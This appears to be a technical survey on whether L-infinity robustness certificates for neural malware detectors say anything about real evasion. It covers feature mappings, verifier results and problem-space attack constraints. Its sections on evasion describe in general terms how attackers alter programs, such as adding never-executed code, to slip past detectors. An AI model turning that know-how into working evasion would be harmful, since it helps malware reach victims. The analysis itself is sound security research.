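# L-infinity Local Robustness as a Model of Evasion for Malware Detectors

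## How software is classified and what local robustness means

A malware detector is a classifier that labels a program malicious or benign. Most detectors in current research are machine-learning models trained on large collections of labelled programs. Researchers first studied local robustness in image classifiers and later applied it to malware detectors. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if its verdict stays the same whenever each number in that input changes by at most a small amount, usually written ε. For some neural networks, software can prove that this property holds.

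A detector with such a proof may still be open to evasion, in which someone changes a malicious program so that the trained detector calls it benign. Whether it is depends on how a program is turned into a list of numbers, and on whether a small change to those numbers resembles what an evader does.

### What detectors take as input

Static detection examines a file without running it. Dynamic detection runs the file in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and records behaviour such as the processes it starts, the files it creates or deletes, and the Windows registry entries it changes. Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER* that static detection is undecidable in general, so no procedure can classify every program correctly, but when it works it stops a malicious file before the file has done anything. Its weakness is that a file's appearance is easy to alter. Saul, Chia and colleagues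 (2026) explain in *Trident* that packing and encryption change how a file looks but not how it behaves, and that changing the behaviour without losing the malicious effect is much harder. Their system takes a majority vote among a model on static features, a set of behaviour rules written by a language model, and the language model's own reading of the sandbox report. On files from 2019 and 2020, it caught 96.4% of malware and raised false alarms on 0.03% of benign files, compared with 93.6% and 0.10% for the static model alone.

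Static detectors commonly take engineered features, raw bytes or an image made from the bytes as input. Engineered features are measurements that experts choose in advance. The best-known set comes from EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows program files, released with code that turns any such file into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). The original vector had 2,351 entries. A second version has 2,381, mainly because it added the file's data directories, a table of pointers to its parts (*Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, 2022). *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third version with 2,568 entries. The 2,381-entry version matters most here because verification researchers have used it.

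The entries are of very different kinds. One is the number of functions the program imports from other libraries. Another 256 give the fraction of the file's bytes that have each possible byte value. Another is 1 if the file has a debug section and 0 otherwise. The names of the imported libraries can't each have their own entry, because the vector has a fixed length and the number of possible names is unlimited. EMBER therefore hashes them, using a fixed calculation to assign each name to one of 256 slots. It hashes the names of individual functions into another 1,024 slots, and unrelated names can land in the same slot in either set.

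In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) sorted the 2,381 entries by type and counted 2,091 hashed values, 16 memory sizes and only 5 flags, with the rest in smaller groups. EMBER computes all of these features without running the file, although the paper describes some as dynamic. Raw values range from 0 to 1 for a flag and from 0 to about 4 billion for a memory size. After rescaling, the flags spanned about 2.6 units and the memory sizes about 308, so a step of one unit covers more than a third of a flag's range but only about a three-hundredth of a memory size's.

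A detector can also use a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255, instead of expert measurements. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, built an early example, MalConv, which had to handle sequences of more than two million bytes. Anderson and Roth retrained MalConv on the files behind EMBER and found it slightly worse than a decision-tree model on engineered features. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, MalConv caught 92.2% of malware and the tree model caught about 93%. Byte models have improved since. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, adapted a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and gave it only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It reached 98.35% accuracy, compared with 95.71% for MalConv. The transformer's false-alarm rate was 1.94% overall but 14.24% on high-entropy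 content, where the bytes look close to random, as they do after compression or encryption.

A file can also be turned into an image, because a byte has the same range of values as a grey pixel. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) credits Nataraj and colleagues with this technique, which lays the bytes out row by row and needs neither disassembly nor execution. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) describes a version in which the first 50,176 bytes fill a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Longer files are truncated, and shorter ones are padded with zeros. Networks designed for photographs then work on programs with little modification. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) points out that the image has structure the file lacks, since every line break separates bytes that were neighbours.

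### The feature mapping and evasion

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) formally sets out a scheme that fits all these designs. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into a vector x = φ(z), and a classifier f turns that vector into a label, f(φ(z)). For EMBER, φ computes the 2,381 numbers. For a grey image, φ cuts, pads and lays out the bytes. The detector's designer chooses φ, and the same program has a different vector under each choice.

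In this notation, an attacker evades the detector by changing a malicious program z that it catches into a program z′ for which f(φ(z′)) is benign. The changed program is useful to the attacker only if it still does its work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes evasion as a deployment-time attack, in which the attacker alters only the inputs to a trained model. NIST traces early instances of evasion to 1988, before the current interest in neural networks, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters.

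High average accuracy is weak evidence that a detector will catch evasive files. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had all missed at first. They scored their baseline detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.997 on ordinary test files and 0.572 when the missed files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop occurs because this score falls when malware makes up a smaller share of the test files. But the same detector scored 0.899 in a test on malware from families new to it, where the share of malware was even smaller, so rarity cannot explain most of the drop. Joyce and colleagues did not establish how each file had escaped detection, and some may have escaped without any deliberate change.

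### Measuring the size of a change

Judging whether a change is small requires a distance between vectors. For example, if x = (3, 0, 5, 2) and x′ = (3, 4, 2, 2), the entries differ by 0, 4, −3 and 0. The four usual distances summarise these differences as follows.

| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries that changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 4 + 3 = 7 |
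| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(16 + 9) = 5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 |

If every entry of x rises by 4, L0 becomes 4, L1 becomes 16 and L2 becomes 8, but L-infinity is still 4 because it measures only the largest change, not how many entries changed. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the same observation about images, where a change to one corner pixel has the same L-infinity size as an equal change to every pixel, though a person would see the two very differently.

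### Local robustness

The epsilon-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under L-infinity this means

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i }.

Despite the name, the set is a box. Each entry has its own interval, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and may take any value there whatever the other entries do. A classifier f is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε).

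Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define local robustness this way and report that the vast majority of work on it uses the L-infinity ball. The L-infinity ball is also the standard example in the field's annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrate a verification problem with a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, a threshold ε and a time limit.

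The property is demanding because it must hold for every image in the ball. If each pixel of a 64 by 64 grey image can move by up to 2 of its 255 steps, a pixel away from the ends of the scale has five possible whole-number values. The ball then contains up to 5⁴⁰⁹⁶ images, a number with 2,863 digits, which is too many to test one at a time. A certificate is instead a proof that covers the whole ball, usually obtained by computing bounds on the network's output.

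The definition also applies only to a single input x, so robustness at one program's vector does not guarantee robustness at another program's. It requires the verdict to be constant but not correct, so a detector that labelled everything benign would be locally robust everywhere. Robinette and colleagues' version for malware classifiers also requires the verdict to match the true label.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) defines local robustness over any neighbourhood of x, meaning any set of inputs that contains x, and treats the L-infinity ball as one well-studied case. Another neighbourhood it describes contains all records that agree with x except in one sensitive attribute, such as gender, which may change by any amount. A constant verdict over that set is a fairness property. The choice of neighbourhood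 is therefore a claim about which changes matter, and it needs a separate justification for each application.

### Where the epsilon-ball came from

The justification for the L-infinity ball came from images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a typical digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and so discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A sensible classifier should therefore not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Limiting the change to each pixel separately is an L-infinity constraint, with ε set by the sensor's precision.

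They also showed why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n pixels by a weight of average size m and adding the results. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. Adding more pixels increases this effect, but the L-infinity size of the change remains ε. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 50,176 pixels, the score rises by about 3.5, while changing one pixel with a weight of average size raises it by 0.00007. This calculation assumes that each pixel can be changed independently of the others.

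Their experiments on handwritten digits used a far larger ε of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. Sensor precision cannot justify a value that large. They argued instead that people could still read the digits easily, so the correct label had not changed. Human perception thus became the usual standard for images. NIST describes changes so small that a person cannot see them, or at least still recognises the original object. L-infinity is a rough stand-in for perception, as the corner-pixel example shows, but for images it gives a workable guarantee that nearby inputs deserve the same label. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each test image in the standard digit collection to its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair was 0.33 apart. Balls of radius 0.1 around those images therefore never overlap, so requiring a constant verdict within each ball cannot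 lead to a contradiction.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same ball to improve classifiers. Adversarial training fits a classifier to examples altered to fool it, paired with their correct labels, and renews those examples as the classifier changes. In its ideal form it picks the classifier's parameters θ to

minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the largest loss(θ, x′, y) for x′ in B(x, ε),

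where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. Finding the largest loss exactly is expensive, so they approximated it with a single calculation per example and gave the ordinary and altered versions equal weight. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same type of alteration that they had trained on, and when the improved classifier was wrong it was still confident, at 81.4% on average. NIST lists adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, at the price of extra computation and, usually, some accuracy on unaltered data. It makes a classifier harder to fool but proves nothing about any particular input.

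When Robinette and colleagues applied local robustness to malware classifiers, they kept the L-infinity ball and put feature vectors and byte pictures where the photographs had been. That carries over two assumptions:

- Every nearby point is a real input. For each vector x′ within ε of φ(z), there is a working program z′ with φ(z′) = x′.
- The attacker needs the change to be small. Any version z′ that an evader would use has a vector φ(z′) within ε of φ(z).

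A proof of local robustness shows that a detector is safe from evasion only if attackers stay inside the ball, because the proof does not cover anything outside it. If the verdict changes at some vector in the ball, the proof fails, but attackers can exploit the change only if some program produces that vector.

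## What an L-infinity certificate of a malware classifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of a trained network, most often local robustness. Its inputs are the network, one vector with its correct label, and the box of vectors around it. It returns one of three answers:

- Robust: the verifier has proved that no vector in the box gets a different label.
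- Not robust: the verifier has found a vector in the box that gets a different label, known as a counterexample.
- Unknown: the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, because its bounds were too loose or its time ran out.

Certified accuracy counts only the robust answers, so an unknown lowers it as much as a counterexample does.

### How bounds pass through a network

A classifier network computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. A network is robust at an input exactly when the smallest margin in the box is above zero (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*). A verifier therefore computes a lower bound on the margin.

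Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The simplest way to get a bound is to start from the interval each input may occupy, compute the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, and pass those intervals to the next layer. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the network is robust. The method never certifies a network that isn't robust, but its bounds are loose because it treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same inputs.

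A small example, adapted from one of Troxell and colleagues' constructions, shows the problem. Suppose an input s may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and

a = ReLU(s + 0.5), b = ReLU(s), margin = 0.2 + a − b.

Interval arithmetic puts a between 0 and 1.5 and b between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. A negative lower bound doesn't prove whether the network is robust. But a is never smaller than b, so the true margin never falls below 0.2 and the network is robust.

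Splitting the range of s at zero shows that the margin is always positive. When s is between −1 and 0, b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.2. When s is between 0 and 1, neither ReLU changes its input, and the margin is 0.2 + (s + 0.5) − s = 0.7. The verifier can get 0.7 only if it keeps each bound as a formula in s, so that the two copies of s cancel.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, combines these two ideas: it carries linear formulas through the layers and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The tools NNV and nnenum use star sets instead, a way of describing the possible values of a layer that also preserves how neurons depend on each other. With enough time, nnenum can settle any case for a ReLU network. NNV can stop at an approximation, which is faster but leaves more unknowns.

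### The exact test for a linear model

A network with no hidden layer needs none of this machinery. With two labels, its margin is a weighted sum of the input entries plus a constant:

m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Let entry i move by δᵢ, where δᵢ lies between −εᵢ and εᵢ. The margin becomes m(x) + Σ wᵢδᵢ. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for images, the worst case pushes every entry the full distance in the direction that hurts: down if its weight is positive, up if its weight is negative. Each entry then costs εᵢ|wᵢ|, and the smallest margin in the box is m(x) − Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|. The model is robust at x exactly when

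m(x) > Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|.

This test is exact, and anyone with the weights can repeat it. The formula uses a single corner of the box as the worst case, whether or not any program has that feature vector.

The sum has one nonnegative term for each entry that may move, so letting more entries move can only remove certificates. If every entry contributed equally to the sum, a box over all 2,381 entries of the EMBER-style vector would require a margin 61 times as large as a box over 39 of them.

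### Robinette and colleagues' feature experiment

In a case study, Robinette and colleagues show this effect on real data from BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, with 2,381 entries per program. They trained three small networks (one linear, one with 4 hidden neurons and one with 16), which all reached 99% accuracy. They then ran NNV and nnenum on each of 100 random test files.

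NNV first classified 500 random vectors from the box and stopped if any got the wrong label. Otherwise it computed a loose bound on the outputs and, if that was inconclusive, a tighter and slower one. Both tools averaged about a second or less per file.

Because the entries have such different scales, Robinette and colleagues set εᵢ as a percentage of each entry's range. This is the same as using an ordinary L-infinity ball after dividing every entry by its range. They also varied which entries could change. In one setting, all 2,381 could. In the others, only the 34 entries they classed as discrete (such as counts of libraries or symbols), only the 5 they classed as continuous (such as entropy), or only those 39 together could change. The table gives the certified accuracy measured with nnenum.

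| Entries free to move | ε, as % of range | Linear | 4 hidden neurons | 16 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01 | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| All 2,381 | 0.05 | 61% | 73% | 71% |
| All 2,381 | 0.1 | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| 39 discrete and continuous | 0.01 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 39 discrete and continuous | 0.05 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 39 discrete and continuous | 0.1 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
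| 34 discrete | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 34 discrete | 0.5 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 34 discrete | 1 | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| 5 continuous | 1 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 continuous | 5 | 84% | 97% | 96% |
| 5 continuous | 10 | 56% | 81% | 82% |

NNV gave the same figures for the linear model in all twelve settings, as it should when an exact test exists. For the networks with hidden neurons, its figures were sometimes lower. With 16 hidden neurons and every entry free to move by 0.1%, NNV certified 27 files and nnenum certified 34. If both tools were correct, the seven extra files were robust and NNV's bounds were too loose to prove it. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the verifier.

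The results only partly support Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more robust. The linear model was the least robust throughout, but the evidence that 16 hidden neurons are better than 4 is weak. When all entries could change by up to 0.05%, the 4-neuron network did better under both tools.

### What the choice of box decides

At 0.1%, the linear model's certified accuracy is 96% if only 39 entries may move and 19% if all may. The classifier, the files and the percentage are the same in both cases, so 77 files lost their certificates only because the other 2,342 entries, most of them hashed values, could also move. Robinette and colleagues take the gap as a sign that more work is needed to determine which features, and which changes to them, are meaningful.

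The large box, which gives the 19% figure, contains vectors that no file can have, such as one where the flag for a debug section equals 0.001. The small box, which gives 96%, leaves out changes that files undergo easily. If a program imports one more function, its import count rises by one, and the value in the hashed slot for the function's name normally grows in magnitude too. A box that lets the count vary but holds the slot fixed does not contain the new program's vector, however large ε is. So 19% should not be read as the pessimistic estimate of protection against evasion, or 96% as the realistic one.

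When ε is a percentage of a feature's range, the box can also contain no possible value except the file's own. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567. An ε of 0.1% lets it move by 0.1% × (567 − 3), or about 0.56. If the feature is a count, it can take only whole numbers, so the only possible value the proof covers is the file's own. An ε of 1% would let the feature move by 5.64, and the box would hold up to ten other counts. At 0.1%, a count needs a range of at least 1,000 before it can change by one.

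The same ε can allow no change to one discrete entry and a huge change to another, because their raw ranges differ so much. The widest range is about 4.3 billion, so an ε of 0.1% allows more than four million steps.

Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that an L-infinity change to a yes-or-no feature "does not yield any significant or meaningful semantic implications" for the original file. They defend the box over all entries as a high-level check because, they say, it will contain some meaningful vectors even if most are not, but they did not test this. A proof over the whole box would cover any vectors in it that come from real programs, but a counterexample may not correspond to any program.

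The figures also combine benign and malicious files. The sample followed the dataset's proportions, so about 43 of the 100 files were malicious. A certificate for a benign file shows that small changes won't cause a false alarm, which is useful but unrelated to evasion. Robinette and colleagues do not give certified accuracy for the malicious files alone, so the share of malware with a certificate is unknown, even within the chosen box.

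Once a tool returns "robust", it is easy to forget how the box was defined. NNV's *Malware Detection*, a tutorial based on the same case study, describes its purpose as verifying that evasion attacks cannot fool a malware classifier. Its code lets only the discrete entries vary, by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The tutorial justifies fixing the hashed entries by saying that an attacker cannot change a file's hash without changing the file. But evaders do change the file, so this is no reason to hold those entries fixed. The tutorial also says attackers can easily alter file size, although Robinette and colleagues classed file size as a memory-related entry, outside the group that the code varies.

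### Malware as images

For their image experiment, Robinette and colleagues used Malimg, a set of 9,339 byte images from 25 malware families. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier and two networks with a small convolutional layer. Each model's accuracy was 98% or 99%. They tested five images from each family, 125 in all, and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 2 or 3 out of 255.

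| Network | Tool | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NNV | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Linear | nnenum | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| Convolutional, size 4 | NNV | 89% | 76% | 62% |
| Convolutional, size 4 | nnenum | 94% | 80% | 66% |
| Convolutional, size 16 | NNV | 88% | 82% | 67% |
| Convolutional, size 16 | nnenum | 90% | 86% | 64% |

These certificates address a different question from the BODMAS ones. Every image in Malimg is malware, and the classifier names its family. Because the classifier has no benign label, a proof can show that the family name stays the same throughout the box, but not that a malicious file is still classified as malicious.

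An ε of 1/255 also does not translate directly into an edit of the file, because after the image is shrunk, a pixel no longer corresponds to a single byte of the original program.

The averages hide large differences between families. At 2/255, NNV certified all five images of at least 12 families under each network, but none from the families Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I under any network. A shortage of training examples does not explain this, since Autorun.K had 81 training images, while Skintrim.N had only 55 and had all five test images certified every time. Robinette and colleagues suggest reporting results by level of difficulty instead of as one overall figure.

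Running time limited the verification. For the larger convolutional network at 3/255, NNV took an average of 710 seconds per image and nnenum took 43. In the linear rows, the tools' results differ by three to five percentage points, even though every image has an exact answer. The margin test extends to 25 labels by comparing the correct one with each of the others. Robinette and colleagues do not explain the difference between the tools' results, which must come from the tools or from how they were set up.

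### Later malware benchmarks

Verifiers have since become much faster on networks of this size. The annual contest includes a malware benchmark, Malbeware, which was already in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In 2026 it had three networks and 150 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that it has about 4,000 inputs and that its smallest network has 102,000 parameters. A linear classifier from 4,096 pixels to 25 families has 102,425 parameters, so the task is probably the Malimg one.

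α,β-CROWN settled all 150 problems, proving 121 robust and finding counterexamples for 29. NNV settled 136 and nnenum 87. The most telling result came from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, tries to bound the margin, and gives up if neither works. It settled 149. Ladner and colleagues included SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to separate good tools from weak ones, and Malbeware now fits that description. Proving robustness for small malware networks in a small L-infinity box is close to routine.

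*A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification*, another benchmark from 2026, uses a box better suited to programs. Its detector takes 1,000 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a particular pair of adjacent bytes occurs anywhere in the file. The detector has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and reached 96% accuracy on 7,690 test files from BODMAS. The published code builds each verification problem by letting some of the entries that are 0 for the given file take any value from 0 to 1, while keeping all other entries fixed.

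By default, then, ε is 1 for the chosen entries, which is their whole range, and 0 for the rest. The box describes a file that may gain certain byte pairs and lose none. Unlike "every entry may move by 0.1%", this is a statement about programs. The box still includes fractional values, although a byte pair is either present or absent, so a counterexample may again match no file. The code contains a rule that would exclude the fractions, but it is switched off. A counterexample must also give the opposite label a score of at least 0.55, so a proof does not rule out a change of verdict with a score below that.

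### How reliable a certified accuracy is

Certified accuracy is measured on one trained network, and training is partly random. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified accuracy, measured with α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network at ε = 0.007, averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks trained to spot frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified accuracy was 11.8 points.

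For comparison, Le and Cao collected 11 papers that reported better certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Picking the best-scoring seed is not a dependable remedy either. Networks that did well on half of the digit images also did well on the other half, but the correlation was weak on the Mars images.

Le and Cao did not test malware and used only ten networks per dataset, but their result is relevant to the BODMAS table because Robinette and colleagues trained just one network of each design. The digit networks varied most at the value of ε where average certified accuracy was near the middle of its range and falling fast. The malware figures fall fastest when all entries may move, from 61% to 19% for the linear model between 0.05% and 0.1%, so a different seed might change those figures most. The choice of files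 adds uncertainty too, since a result of 19% on 100 files is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%. That uncertainty could explain the three-point difference between the networks with 4 and 16 hidden neurons, but the contrast between 19% and 96% is far too large. Both of those figures also come from the same trained model.

The verifier can also be wrong. A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but a "robust" answer is hard to check because that means ruling out every possible counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the true answer to a contest problem is generally not known in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept "not robust" if the counterexample is valid. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof of robustness can go unnoticed.

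Researchers have responded by building problems with known answers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou et al. (2025) trained networks to contain counterexamples that ordinary searches miss, so any verifier that returns "robust" is demonstrably wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in leading tools. Troxell and colleagues instead used networks that are robust by construction, like the pair of ReLU neurons above. Their tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in popular verifiers.

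Rounding is a recurring cause. Many proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round at every step. Le and Cao cite a benchmark aimed at such errors, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. Until 2026, the contest also accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated box, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The organisers now require counterexamples to lie exactly inside the box.

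In the main part of the 2026 contest, which had 3,373 problems, the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 58 for nnenum, including two on Malbeware. They recorded none for NNV or for Vibecheck, the second-place verifier overall, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These counts include only errors that someone could demonstrate. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues aim to make verifiers output each robustness proof in a form that a separate program can check.

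## Evasion described as changes to programs

A certificate covers a set of feature vectors, but an evader edits programs, so comparing the two requires a precise account of which edits an evader can make and which vectors those edits produce. Pierazzi and colleagues gave such an account in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), and Ling and colleagues credit them with the first general mathematical treatment of the subject. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues published an extended version of the paper in 2025.

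The problem space is the set of real objects, here programs, and the feature space is the set of vectors. A feature-space attack edits a vector directly without producing a program, whereas a problem-space attack edits the program itself and produces a working file.

### Why a vector may belong to no program

For photographs, changing the feature vector is nearly the same as changing the image, because the pixel values are the image. An attacker can round the altered values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and save them as a picture. A malware detector's feature mapping φ usually has no inverse, because some vectors correspond to no program and others correspond to more than one.

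Different programs can share a vector because φ discards information. For example, EMBER's byte counts record how often each byte value occurs but not where, and its hashed slots merge unrelated names. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, traces the problem to this loss of information. Other vectors correspond to no program. The 256 byte fractions must add up to 1, so no file matches a vector in which one fraction has risen and the others are unchanged.

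*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes its detector's mapping from inputs to feature space as injective, which would mean that no two inputs map to the same point. This is false for EMBER's features, but the paper's argument depends only on the fact that many points in feature space match no valid input.

The mapping also has no usable derivative (the rate at which the features respond to a tiny edit), because programs change by whole bytes and instructions. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for images can therefore show which entries of the vector an attacker would want to change, but not which edit to the program would change them.

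Ling and colleagues give two reasons why a feature-space attack may fail. The attacker may find no file that matches the desired feature vector, or may find one that the detector still catches. The second can happen only if the match is inexact, because the detector gives the same verdict to any two files with the same vector.

### The four constraints

In Pierazzi and colleagues' account, the attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to a program z to obtain T(z). The sequence is valid if it meets four constraints, which they write together as Γ. The table compares a typical attack on an image classifier with their attack on a detector of malicious Android apps.

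| Constraint | Requirement | Image attack | Android attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can carry out every step | Change any pixel, in whole steps from 0 to 255 | Add code from benign apps |
| Preserved semantics | The object keeps its meaning or behaviour | The change stays below a set size | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The result passes for a genuine object | The change stays below a set size | The code comes from real apps, and the changed app installs and starts |
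| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic clean-up does not undo the change | Not considered | The change survives the removal of redundant code |

For images, a limit on the size of the change serves as both the second and third constraints. The epsilon-ball is therefore one instance of this framework, suited to objects that people look at. The Android column has no limit on distance.

The available transformations depend on the attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) notes that ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing a static import requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues list the transformations available against a detector that reads sandbox reports. Their attacker can add entries in all 13 categories of recorded behaviour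 and replace entries in every category except the system functions a program looks up. It can't remove entries, because that would require rewriting the source code. A claim of robustness against this attacker doesn't cover the malware's developer, who can rewrite the code.

Pierazzi and colleagues treat plausibility as a set of manual checks. In the Android attack, they also allow each piece of added code at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous, because an app with many new permissions looks suspicious. Real attackers need not follow such limits. A certificate that covers only plausible programs therefore protects only where another part of the defence rejects implausible ones.

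Preprocessing means any automatic clean-up before classification, such as deleting code that can never run. The formal condition is A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up operation A that the attacker expects, which means that clean-up must not alter the changed program T(z). This is stricter than evasion requires, since clean-up could alter the program and still leave a benign verdict. Pierazzi and colleagues also recommend that defenders use this constraint to find weak features. They cite earlier work in which a detector of malicious PDF files relied on whether a document contained font objects, a feature that is easy to change and discard. In the extended version, Cortellazzi and colleagues replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts", where artifacts are traces of editing that a tool might spot without machine learning.

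Ling and colleagues restate the requirements for Windows programs. The changed file must follow the file format, still run, and still do its malicious work. Separating these requirements is useful because a correctly formatted file may crash, and a file that runs may have lost its harmful function.

The Android experiment showed that an attacker can meet all four constraints at once. Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to test a linear detector and a hardened version of it. Their software successfully edited between 73.3% and 89.5% of the malicious test apps that had been caught, depending on the detector and on how benign the result had to look. Every app it successfully edited evaded the detector.

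### Checking that the program still works

Of the four constraints, preserved semantics is the hardest to verify. Pierazzi and colleagues define it through a suite of automated tests. If τ(z) is the observed result of running z under test τ, the condition is

τ(z) = τ(T(z)) for every test τ in the suite.

They use tests because program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. Suppose program A prints 0, and program B runs some other program P with its output hidden and then prints 0. A and B behave the same exactly when P stops, so a procedure that could always judge equivalence could also determine whether any program stops, contradicting Turing's result.

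The result rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but proving that one particular edit preserves behavior can still be easy. If added code never runs and the program never inspects its own file, the original instructions do what they did before. Pierazzi and colleagues relied on this kind of argument. They could not explore every path through each changed app, so they also ran what they called a smoke test, starting the app in an emulator to check quickly for obvious damage.

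A program that passes its tests may still fail on an untested input or execution path. The test environment can also hide differences between the original and edited programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran each file for 150 seconds, without a network connection for safety, so they chose three malware families that act maliciously even offline. Malware that waits for instructions from a server might do nothing in such a test, whether or not an edit had broken it. Gimenez and colleagues note that some malware also checks whether it is running in a virtual machine and, if so, doesn't run its harmful part.

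Repeated runs of an unchanged program can also differ. In *Tarallo* (2025), a study of evasion against detectors that read sequences of system calls, the same malware sample produced different sequences across sandbox runs, so the researchers ran each sample five times. One matching run is therefore weak evidence that an edit preserved a program's behaviour, and one mismatch doesn't prove that the edit broke the program.

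A test for identical behaviour can also be too strict. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) gives the example of ransomware that encrypts files directly in one version and by injecting code into another process in a later one. The victim loses the files either way, but the two versions would fail a test that compares their actions. An attacker needs the harmful effect but can often accept a change in how the program achieves it.

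If the test suite accepts broken programs, it inflates an attack's success rate, because some of the counted evasions would do no harm. The same error makes a certificate harder to obtain but no less valid, because the proof has to cover more programs. Rejecting working variants is the dangerous error for a certificate, because the proof then leaves out programs that an attacker could use.

### Side-effect features

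Even with a valid edit, an attacker rarely gets exactly the wanted vector. Suppose z has the vector x, and the attacker wants x + δ. The obvious plan is to find a piece of code o whose own vector is δ and add it to z. In Pierazzi and colleagues' abstract example, this plan fails because combining the two takes extra work. Duplicate names need changing, classes need declaring, and a new function call needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends on. Those changes have features of their own, so the result is

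φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η holds the side-effect features, the changes that appear only because the program has to satisfy Γ.

The same addition can have different side effects in different programs. With four yes-or-no features, a program might have x = (1, 0, 0, 1). The attacker wants to switch on the second feature, so δ = (0, 1, 0, 0), but the code that does this needs a library that switches on the third. The side effect is η = (0, 0, 1, 0), and the new vector is (1, 1, 1, 1). Another program that already uses the library might have x = (1, 0, 1, 1), and adding the same code to it has no side effect.

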